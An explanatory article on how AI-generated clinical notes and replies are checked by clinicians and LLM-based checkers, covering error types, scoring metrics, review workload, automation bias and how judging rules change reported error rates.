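# Automated checking of AI-generated clinical text: testing claims of clinician-level performance

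## Generated clinical text and how it is checked today

Hospitals and clinics now use large language models to write the first version of many texts that clinicians used to write themselves, such as visit notes, summaries of hospital stays and replies to patients' messages. Each text is a *draft* until a clinician accepts it into the patient's record, a step called *sign-off*. The usual safeguard against errors is the clinician's reading of the draft before sign-off. A *checker* is software that does part of this review by assessing whether a draft is accurate, complete or safe. Most checkers also run on language models, and developers describe some of them as performing at the level of a clinician. The meaning of that claim depends on the kind of draft, which errors count, and how "the level of a clinician" is defined.

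### Kinds of draft and their sources

The most familiar kind of AI-generated clinical text is the visit note. An *AI scribe* records a consultation and drafts a note from the recording. According to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), nearly two-thirds of the US hospitals that use the Epic record system had adopted such a tool by January 2026.

Other drafts start from text. A discharge summary condenses the notes and results in the patient's record from a hospital stay. The model writes a radiology impression, the short conclusion of an imaging report, from the report's longer "findings" section. A translation starts from a finished document, such as an English account of a hospital stay that a Spanish-speaking patient needs to read. A reply to a patient starts from the patient's message, sometimes along with the patient's record.

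Uptake varies by the kind of text. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of US physicians reported using AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% for visit notes, charts or billing codes, 19% for draft replies to patients (up from 9% in 2024) and 18% for translation. Surveys of organisations give higher figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reported that 68% of health systems had adopted AI note-taking, but only some of the clinicians in those systems may use it.

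A checker has to compare the draft with its source, and sources vary widely in length. In the five collections of documents that Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used to test a checker, the findings section of a chest X-ray report averaged about 8 sentences, a recorded consultation 52, and the notes behind a discharge summary 359. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, included answers to patients' medication questions among the six kinds of draft in their test set. The question alone often gave too little context to verify the answer, so the checker had to rely on its own medical knowledge.

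### From recording to sign-off

In an invented consultation, a man of 62 tells his GP that he has had a dry cough for three weeks and that he stopped his ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, last Friday. The GP replies that the drug might be causing the cough and asks him to come back in two weeks. An AI scribe turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model condenses the transcript into a note, perhaps with a letter or suggested clinical codes. The GP reads the note, corrects it and signs it off, and later readers will treat it as the record of what happened.

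England relies heavily on clinicians reading the output. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output before any further action. Clinicians keep full responsibility for the accuracy of the record, and Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) adds that NHS England recommends extra validation in complex cases such as translation. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, some products that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician's review fall outside the medical-device rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 scribes in use, none regulated as a medical device, and reported that the patient watchdog Healthwatch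 England had found mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses.

A checker could act at three points along this path:

- **Before the clinician sees the draft.** Abridge, a company that sells a scribe, describes software that detects unsupported claims in a first draft and rewrites them automatically. This spares the clinician some corrections. It also means that a mistaken rewrite arrives looking like any other sentence.
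- **Beside the clinician during review.** CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built at Stanford, puts red flags on draft sentences that the source appears not to support and blue flags on source sentences that look important and missing from the draft.
- **Afterwards, in an audit.** The checker examines a batch of finished notes. It cannot stop an error from entering those notes, but it can show which errors a product keeps making.

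There is some early evidence for the middle option. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, Bedi and colleagues found that the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% without CARE to 79.0% with it, and reviews took no longer. Clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, and CARE's flags accounted for the rest of the gain. The heart-failure summaries in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* offer a simpler aid, which gives no verdict but links key details to the source documents, so that a physician can look up a statement instead of searching the record for it.

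Audits of AI-generated notes already happen, but people do most of the judging. Greene, in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, describes how the US health system Kaiser Permanente analysed clinicians' feedback from a ten-week pilot in early 2024 before it deployed an AI scribe across 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, automated the audit. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, had a language model search the resulting 565 notes for errors, and kept only the errors that survived review by a panel of models instructed to refute them. They found at least one such error in 31.3% of the notes. A physician co-author who reviewed a sample blind upheld 20 of 21 findings. The notes were drafts that no clinician had corrected, so the error rate in signed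 records could well be lower.

### Fabrication, omission and misstated certainty

A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a statement in a draft that its source does not support. Nobody in the ramipril consultation mentions allergies, so a note containing "No known drug allergies" contains a fabrication. An *omission* is clinically relevant information that the draft leaves out, as when the note records the cough and the return visit but not that the man has stopped his ramipril. *Misstated certainty* is presenting a claim as more or less certain than it is in the source. The GP thought the drug might be responsible, so a note containing "Cough caused by ramipril" records a suspicion as a diagnosis.

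All three occur in practice. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. During one such call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still included an examination section describing the rash. People also record uncertain findings as definite. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a human-written note that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis.

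Some errors are hard for a checker to detect. The audit found that two products recorded a treatment as given when the clinician had proposed it and then explicitly retracted it. A checker that only looks for supporting words will find them in the transcript. Mistranscriptions are harder still to detect. If the speech software replaces one drug name with another, the note will match the transcript, and a checker without access to the audio cannot identify the error.

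### From word overlap to LLM judges

Researchers have long scored generated text by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same source. ROUGE, a common family of scores, counts the words or short word sequences that the two texts share. Suppose the human-written note reads "He has stopped taking ramipril." The draft "He has started taking ramipril" shares four of its five words and scores 0.80 on the single-word version of ROUGE. "Ramipril discontinued by patient" is correct but scores 0.22. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general objection that such scores measure similarity of wording, not medical correctness.

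The method also needs a human-written text for comparison, which doesn't exist in daily use because the AI drafts the note in the clinician's place. The human-written notes available for research are poor references. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found material discrepancies in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Their standard was strict, since more than half of the discrepancies were missing facts and a clinician may omit a detail on purpose. Still, they graded about a third of the discrepancies in the first collection as critical. A draft that reported these details correctly would score lower because it differed from the clinician's note.

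An *LLM judge* is a large language model that receives the source, the draft and a set of criteria, and returns a score, a label or a list of errors. It does not need a comparison text. It can recognise that "discontinued" means "stopped", but it can also make mistakes that a word count cannot. Aali and colleagues show a radiology draft that ended "Suggestive of pneumonia" although the findings ruled out any sign of it. The physician graded the draft high risk. A model without special training graded it low risk, and the only error it listed was that the draft denied an opacity in the lungs, although the findings also ruled one out.

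Judges can also mark text down for the wrong things. The cancer-care company Careology had a Mistral model score 103 summaries of patients' data, and several scored low on completeness. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) inspected those summaries by hand in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* and found that they scored low mainly because the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence.

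A *jury* combines the verdicts of several LLM judges, usually by majority vote. Its members may be different models, repeated runs of one model, or one model with differently worded instructions. Combining verdicts is meant to cancel out the members' errors, which works only if they make different errors. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, adding a second family of models and a tiebreaker to the stricter judge changed the share of candidate errors that passed by one percentage point.

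### Scoring a checker on 100 drafts

Researchers score a checker against a *reference standard*, a set of expert labels that they treat as correct. In a hypothetical example, clinicians label 100 drafts and find 20 of them unsafe, and a checker then flags 24.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drafts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe drafts | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

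*Prevalence* is the share of all drafts that are unsafe, here 20%. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe drafts that the checker flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of safe drafts that it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged drafts that are unsafe, here 16 of 24, or 67%. At this precision, one in three of the flags a clinician reviews is a false alarm.

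*F1* combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

For this checker it is 0.73. The 72 safe drafts that the checker correctly left alone do not enter the formula.

Precision and F1 change with prevalence even when the checker stays the same. If only 10 of the 100 drafts are unsafe, the same sensitivity and specificity give 8 correct flags and 9 false ones. Precision drops to 47% and F1 to 0.59.

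An F1 score means little unless the reader knows what share of the drafts were unsafe. Aali and colleagues varied the severity of the errors in their test drafts so that about half would be unsafe. A checker that flagged every draft in such a set would reach an F1 of about 0.67. Their training method raised the average F1 of five models on the safe-or-unsafe decision from 0.66 to 0.83, which is a more modest result when compared with 0.67 than with zero. The score also depends on the number of categories. Their trained version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 0.85 when separating safe drafts from unsafe ones and 0.59 when assigning one of four risk grades to the same drafts.

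### What "clinician-level" can mean

The phrase most often means that the checker agrees with clinicians as often as clinicians agree with one another. For example, HLTH (2026) reported that VeriFact, a checker that compares each statement in a hospital summary with the patient's record, matched clinicians' judgments 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This comparison is sensible. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends that studies report agreement among experts first, because a judge may fall short of perfect agreement only because experts differ on the task. But high agreement doesn't show that a checker finds unsafe drafts. In the table above, a checker that never flagged anything would agree with the clinicians on 80 of the 100 drafts and miss all the unsafe ones.

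A more demanding claim is that the checker finds as many real errors as a clinician does. Testing this requires the checker and clinicians to review the same drafts, containing known errors, under the same conditions. The result can differ by type of error. When Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single flaw, the judges did well on added or altered content but little better than chance on omissions. They cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. VeriFact's 93.2% covers only the statements that a summary contains, so it doesn't measure how well VeriFact detects omissions.

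The most important claim for patients is that care with the checker is as safe as care with ordinary clinician review. This depends partly on what clinicians do once a checker is in place, and hardly anyone has tested it. The reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed risks to patients. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, clinicians scored model-written notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and physician-written ones 4.50, but these scores are opinions about the documents and do not measure what happened to patients treated using them. NHS England lists over-reliance among the risks of scribes, and a checker could add to it. If clinicians stop reading the 76 drafts that the checker in the table did not flag, the 4 unsafe ones among them will go into the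 record unread.

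## Estimate what clinician review costs and what it misses

The usual case for automated checkers is an argument about workload:

1. Language models are producing more and more drafts.
2. A clinician has to review each draft before sign-off.
3. Review takes time that clinicians do not have.
4. People overlook errors in fluent text.
5. Software must therefore do some of the checking.

The evidence for the first four steps is uneven. AI-generated drafts are becoming more common, and some contain significant errors. But AI scribes tend to save clinicians a little time even when review time is counted, and the clearest experiment on clinicians' trust in machine output used mammograms rather than clinical notes.

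### How many drafts need review

*Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of AI scribes, cites a large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million consultations within 14 months. That averages about 360 drafts per physician, or roughly one per working day. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, counted about 180 notes per clinician over 18 months at Capio, a Swedish healthcare provider. Both averages include people who started late or hardly used the tool. Most of the review burden probably falls on a smaller group of heavy users, who may face 20 drafts in a day.

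Some drafts have no use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 health professionals in New York City. The software drafted a reply to every patient message, although 80% of the messages received no response. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. Before buying a tool to check drafts, a health system in this position could cut its review work by generating fewer of them.

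Few people dispute that the remaining drafts need review. *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, an early study from Mass General Brigham, reported that 7% of AI replies to patients would have been unsafe if sent unedited. Someone has to read every reply to find the unsafe ones. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors who had seen AI-generated notes from a simulated ward round expected to review, edit and approve every note themselves.

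Some products are designed to enforce review. The scribe used at Capio, made by the Swedish company Tandem Health, requires a review period before a clinician can move a note into the record, and it lets managers monitor how often clinicians edit. The delay doesn't ensure that clinicians read the note.

### What scribe trials found about time

Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of three groups for two months from November 2024. One group received Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another received Nabla, a rival scribe, and the third worked as usual. Time spent in notes fell by 9.5% among Nabla users compared with the third group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The estimated reduction for DAX users was 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase. *A Randomized-Clinical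 Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the preprint of the same trial, adds a direct comparison, in which Nabla users saved 7.8% more than DAX users, with an interval that barely excluded zero. In both scribe groups, physicians used the product in only about a third of their visits, which probably diluted the effect.

Compared with the control group, scribe users' scores on the Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions that runs from 10 to 50, improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. DAX users improved without clearly saving time, so a scribe may make the work easier without making it shorter. The result is tentative because burnout was a secondary outcome and the physicians knew whether they had a scribe.

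They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. The trial recorded one mild adverse event. The ratings cover only the inaccuracies that physicians noticed.

Other recent studies used a range of designs:

- Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarises a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of clinicians start using the tool at different times and chance decides the order.
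- ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) covers a cohort study at five US academic institutions. Its researchers compared changes over time among clinicians with and without a scribe. EHR stands for electronic health record.
- Tan (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, reports on 169 consultations in Singapore, where trained observers timed nine clinicians at work.
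- MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 198,000 emergency visits at four sites.
- *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* compared emergency visits with and without a scribe, adjusting for differences between the patients.

| Source | Measure | Change with an AI scribe |
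|---|---|---|
| Consultant360 | Documentation time per day | 22 minutes less |
| ReachMD | EHR and documentation time per 8-hour session | 13 to 16 minutes less |
| Tan | Documentation time per consultation | 0.8 minutes less |
| MGRI Blog | Median documentation time per note | 1.6 minutes less |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | On-shift documentation time per visit | 1.2 minutes less |

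For a clinician who sees 20 patients in a day and uses the scribe for all of them, the per-patient savings add up to between 16 and 32 minutes a day, broadly in line with the daily figures. That is useful, but far short of eliminating paperwork.

The measures in the table combine writing, reading and correcting, so the savings are what remained after whatever review the clinicians did. This weakens the claim that clinicians have no time for review, at least for visit notes, because reviewing a draft usually takes less time than writing the note from scratch. But a clinician who skims the draft also saves time, so time savings alone don't show whether the drafts were good or the review was careless. The cohort study at the five institutions did not assess note quality. The stepped-wedge trial offers some reassurance, since Consultant360 reports no loss of note quality.

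#### Why the savings look larger in some reports

Documentation time can fall for reasons unrelated to the scribe. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, includes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time in notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, while non-users' time in the same setting fell from 5.0 to 4.7. The users' drop of 30 seconds per visit was only 12 seconds larger than the non-users' drop.

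*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (September 2026), a hospital study covering several sites and professions, concluded that the scribe reduced the burden of documentation. It compared periods before and after the scribe was introduced, so its design alone can't separate the scribe's effect from other changes over the same months.

Headline figures can also describe the best result rather than the typical one. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours work fell by "up to" 16.6%, and that advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, regained 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. A hospital that employs mostly physicians shouldn't expect the highest figures.

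The review time a study captures also depends on which part of the day it timed. HTN's *GOSH goes live with AI scribe in outpatient services* (2025) reported that appointments became 8.2% shorter in an NHS trial of more than 17,000 patient interactions, led by Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH). Clinicians checked and edited every note and letter before saving it, according to GOSH's *GOSH led trial of AI scribe technology shows transformative benefits*. If they did some of this after the patient left, the appointment length would not include that time.

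The observers in Singapore avoided this problem by timing preparation, consultation and later documentation together. The total fell from 13.7 to 13.2 minutes per patient, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77.1% of the consultation, up from 69.6%. They seem to have spent the time they saved on the patient, so it was not available for more careful review.

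### How long the review itself takes

Sanmark and colleagues timed editing on its own. When clinicians at Capio edited a draft, the median time between their first and last change was 93 seconds, and this did not fall significantly as they gained experience. At 93 seconds each, editing 20 notes a day would take 31 minutes.

The 93-second median is a rough guide to review time because it leaves out any reading before the first change and includes interruptions between changes. The analysis also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded editing. Clinicians may have accepted these notes unchanged, corrected them later in the record system, or discarded them. Counting them as zero seconds would make the median much lower, but it would ignore the time a clinician spends reading a draft closely and finding nothing wrong. A better measure would be the time from opening the draft to signing it, excluding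 idle periods.

The same study shows how much the choice of measure matters. In a survey, 177 established users estimated that a typical note took them 4.72 minutes with the scribe and 6.69 without it. They were relying on memory, and all of them had kept using the product. Some of the study's co-authors have ties to Tandem Health, although an independent analyst ran the statistics.

Reviewing an AI scribe's notes can take up some of the time the scribe saves. In the primary care simulation reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of the consultation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. Clinicians then needed extra time to review and edit the note, and the overall reduction in encounter length was not statistically significant.

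Longer drafts take longer to check. In the analysis of 198,000 emergency visits, AI scribes produced longer notes and saved 1.6 minutes per note, while human scribes saved 3.3. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) also reports a modest saving and longer notes. The next clinician to open the record has to read the extra text too, and studies of the note author's time do not include that reading.

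#### Replies to patients

The workload argument is stronger for messages. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds each. A reply that takes a minute to verify therefore takes more time than the average message, even if writing it would have taken longer.

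AI drafts do not reliably save this time. Researchers at Dartmouth College analysed more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) adds that they also contained unnecessary detail. Before deleting a sentence, the physician has to decide that the patient doesn't need it.

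The difference from visit notes makes sense because a scribe works from a recording of what the clinician said and did. A reply often depends on a decision the clinician hasn't made yet, so the draft is based on a guess, and the clinician still has to work out the answer to judge it.

### What reviewers miss

Edit records alone are not a reliable measure of careless review, because an accurate draft needs no changes. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service, clinicians accepted 58% of drafts unchanged, and the evaluators found some fabricated or incorrect content. If about three in ten of those drafts contained errors, as in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the clinicians could have corrected every faulty draft and still left 58% unchanged.

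An evaluator can estimate what reviewers miss by comparing signed notes with their sources, or by having clinicians review drafts that contain known errors. In the preliminary study of CARE, the Stanford checker, clinicians reviewing drafts without its help covered only 50.4% of the omissions. The study was small and the figure is for one kind of error, but it suggests that clinician review can leave many omissions uncorrected.

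*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Fluent text may encourage it, because a sentence can sound confident whether or not the source supports it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, called this concern plausible but found no study that directly tested whether generative models make the bias more likely.

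The clearest experimental estimate in that review comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

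| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the machine's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the right category less than half the time, and less experienced radiologists did worse. This is strong evidence that a clinician's approval is not an independent check if the clinician sees the machine's answer first.

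The percentages do not apply to sign-off, because choosing a category for an ambiguous image is a different task from noticing that a note contains an examination that never happened. A GP who reads the draft straight after the consultation also remembers what the patient said, which should make some fabrications obvious. This advantage shrinks if the GP leaves the drafts until the evening. The radiologists had the image in front of them, but a doctor signing a discharge summary may never have seen some of the events it describes, and the evidence against a false statement may be in a document that nobody has opened.

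Under time pressure, clinicians review a note less thoroughly when it looks good enough, according to *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026). Errors they miss can then spread, because clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, and other staff use the record for treatment, billing and legal purposes.

#### Measuring misses locally

A hospital can estimate how often its clinicians miss errors by running a simulation. Clinicians review realistic drafts, some containing planted errors, alongside the sources, as they would on a normal day. The organisers record how many errors of each type the clinicians correct, how many faulty drafts they approve unedited, and how long they spend on each draft. An edit that fixes the grammar but leaves a wrong dose should count as a miss.

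Small simulations give imprecise estimates. Suppose 10 clinicians each see 10 planted errors and together correct 60 of the 100. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and the true uncertainty is greater because a careful clinician is likely to do well on all 10. Clinicians who know they are being tested may also read more attentively than usual, so the result is probably closer to a best case.

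### What a clinician loses by not writing

Writing a note may be part of working out what is wrong with the patient, which the workload argument leaves out. To write the sentence in the ramipril example, the GP has to decide how confident to be that the drug caused the cough. Given a draft that reads "Cough caused by ramipril", the GP only has to decide whether to object. Even a reviewer who catches every factual error might do less of this thinking.

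For now this is more a concern than a finding. *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, in The Medical Republic, quotes a commentary that calls for research into how scribes affect trainees' reasoning, skill acquisition and supervision, and predicts an "AI-native generation" of clinicians who will have trained with these tools from the start. These trainees may never build up the years of practice in organising a case that an experienced doctor can fall back on after they stop writing notes. A study of minutes saved would not detect this.

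In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants worried that an AI scribe's summary could anchor the clinician, meaning that its first account of the case would shape later judgments. One clinician said that "10 people with depression are 10 different people". But the scribe also prompted clinicians about assessments they had missed, such as a risk assessment, which could help their reasoning. The study was qualitative, so it can't establish which effect is larger.

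Some evidence also suggests that people still write better notes than AI scribes. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the 'modest savings' chapter* (2026) describes one study that found modest time savings in primary care and another that favoured human-written notes. If the draft is worse than what the clinician would have written, the reviewer has to improve it as well as remove mistakes. A checker that only looks for unsupported statements would not help with a note that is accurate but badly organised.

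### Sign-off and expert evaluation are different burdens

Clinicians also review drafts for research and audit, which takes much longer than sign-off. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes*, an Australian study, three experienced GPs were asked to watch a video of each consultation and then rate the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI scribe had written them. If a consultation lasts 10 minutes, the three raters spend a combined 30 minutes watching it before they score anything, compared with a median of 93 seconds for an edit at Capio.

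Expert evaluation also takes more work as it becomes more detailed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences to compare 18 configurations of a note-writing system. The audit by Fox and colleagues began with 13,678 candidate errors in 565 notes, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. A clinician spending two minutes on each of these would need almost 200 hours. Two clinicians judged samples, and language models judged the rest.

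Sign-off and evaluation are done by different people, and the two workloads grow for different reasons. Clinicians sign off every draft, so that work grows with the number of patients. Evaluation usually covers a sample of drafts, and grows when a developer changes the model, adds a specialty or wants more detailed labels. An LLM judge that replaces expert raters can save a research team hundreds of hours and still save no time for the clinicians who sign the notes. A checker reduces sign-off work only if it lets clinicians read less or correct drafts faster, and researchers can only establish that by timing clinicians who use it.

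The distinction also affects what "clinician-level" means. An expert rater has the source, instructions to look for errors and time to do it, whereas the clinician at sign-off may have half a minute and a waiting patient. A checker could perform worse than the rater and still find more errors than ordinary sign-off, but a study that uses only expert raters can't show whether it does.

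## Decide what the checker must find and how strictly

An error rate for AI-generated notes means little without the rules used to count the errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates for medical summaries that range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range reflects better and worse models, but some of it comes from choices the evaluators made:

- the source they checked the draft against
- whether they counted claims, sentences or whole notes
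- which types of error they included
- how serious an error had to be
- whether a reasonable clinical inference counted as supported

A hospital has to make the same choices before it can test a checker or compare two scribes.

### How one audit reached "one note in three"

The audit of three commercial scribes by Fox and colleagues illustrates these choices, because the team published its counting rules and then changed one of them. Of the 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of UK primary care clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated US outpatient visits from a public research collection. The team wrote the other 40, including 30 with planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two products received audio. The third received transcripts and generated two notes per consultation, using different templates. The three products produced 565 notes in total.

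The counting had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a specific kind of failure and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and 5,898 passed this filter.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute the candidate if they defensibly could. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 candidates.

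At least one upheld error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The searches overlapped, so the 618 findings include repeats and probably represent about 265 distinct errors. The repeats don't affect the share of notes with an error.

The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. One note recorded half the correct paracetamol dose. Another, from a consultation about chest pain, recorded an aspirin allergy although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. Because of that error, a later doctor might withhold aspirin if the patient had a heart attack. In 93 findings, the scribe invented a name or sex for the patient, and it called one patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient.

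The share of affected notes was 43.4% for the UK recordings, 28.3% for the US visits and 18.3% for the scenarios with planted details, so the planted details do not explain the high rate. The overall figure depends on the mix of consultations. Rates for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but the products cannot be ranked fairly on these rates because they received different inputs.

The physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 findings, and a clinician with no other role in the study checked a small sample blind and upheld 12 of 12. The two also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. If they are right about those 13, the 31.3% figure is too low. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags.

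Composo employees wrote the audit. The company sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and a high error rate helps to sell them. The employees used none of the company's commercial products in the study, and they released their prompts and all 618 findings for others to check.

### The same candidates under a lenient instruction

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 rejudge the 1,295 candidate errors in about a fifth of the notes. They changed only the review instruction, keeping the model, evidence and settings the same. Under the earlier, strict instruction, the model was to reject a candidate whenever it was uncertain. Under the lenient one, it was to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

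| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient instruction raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, and all 902 verdicts that changed went from rejected to upheld. The share of notes found to contain an error rose from 28% to 97%, so a vendor and a critic could truthfully report very different error rates for the same notes. Switching models under the strict instruction had a smaller effect, but it still doubled the share of notes with an error.

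Comparisons between products also depended on the instruction. The strict panel upheld a share of candidates 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the share was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst products switched ranks. If a hospital ranks scribes by a single error rate, the ranking may depend partly on how the evaluator worded the prompt.

Strictness also affects which kinds of error the panel upholds. In the full audit, it upheld 32.2% of candidate errors about a wrong dose or measurement and 24.6% of those about fabricated content, but only 6.1% of omissions and 4.5% of plans written up as done or definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer told to refute the candidate error will usually find a reason to excuse the omission. The largest change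 was for text under the wrong heading, where the share upheld rose from 4.3% to 88.5% when the instruction became lenient.

Neither instruction gives the true error rate, and the better choice depends on the purpose. A strict standard suits a complaint to a vendor, where every alleged error should hold up if the vendor disputes it. When the aim is to find anything worth fixing, a lenient standard is better, but it produces more to read. In the sample, the lenient reviewer upheld 8.9 findings per note and the strict panel upheld 1.2. For a clinician with 20 notes a day, that is 178 flags instead of about 23, including duplicates.

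### When an inference counts as support

Evaluators who require a literal match in the transcript can report far more errors than those who accept paraphrase and inference. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge assess notes from 100 consultations under two rules. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% when the judge counted every claim not directly stated in the transcript, but fell to 9.1% when it accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%.

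These are some of their examples, with the verdict under the more permissive rule:

| Relation to the transcript | In the transcript | In the note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Pain "after every meal" | Postprandial pain | Supported |
| Equivalent drug name | Glucophage | Metformin | Supported |
| Inference | Burning stomach pain, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
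| No basis | Nothing relevant | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated |
| Contradiction | Allergic to penicillin only | Allergic to sulfonamides | Hallucinated |

Most of this is uncontroversial. Clinicians would soon ignore a checker that objected to "metformin" because the patient had used the brand name. The inference row is more difficult. In the paper's sample consultation, a man who takes ibuprofen every day describes burning stomach pain. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, orders tests and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, but never names a diagnosis. The permissive rule accepts the AI-generated note, which lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without marking it as likely rather than certain.

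The rule also accepts "Alert, in no acute distress", although nobody in the transcript comments on the patient's alertness or distress, or takes any vital signs. It also accepts a possible specialist referral that the doctor never mentioned. These additions are plausible, but a later reader would take them for the doctor's own observations and plans. The note also turns "about fifteen years" of smoking into a "15 pack-year history", which is correct only if the man smoked a pack a day.

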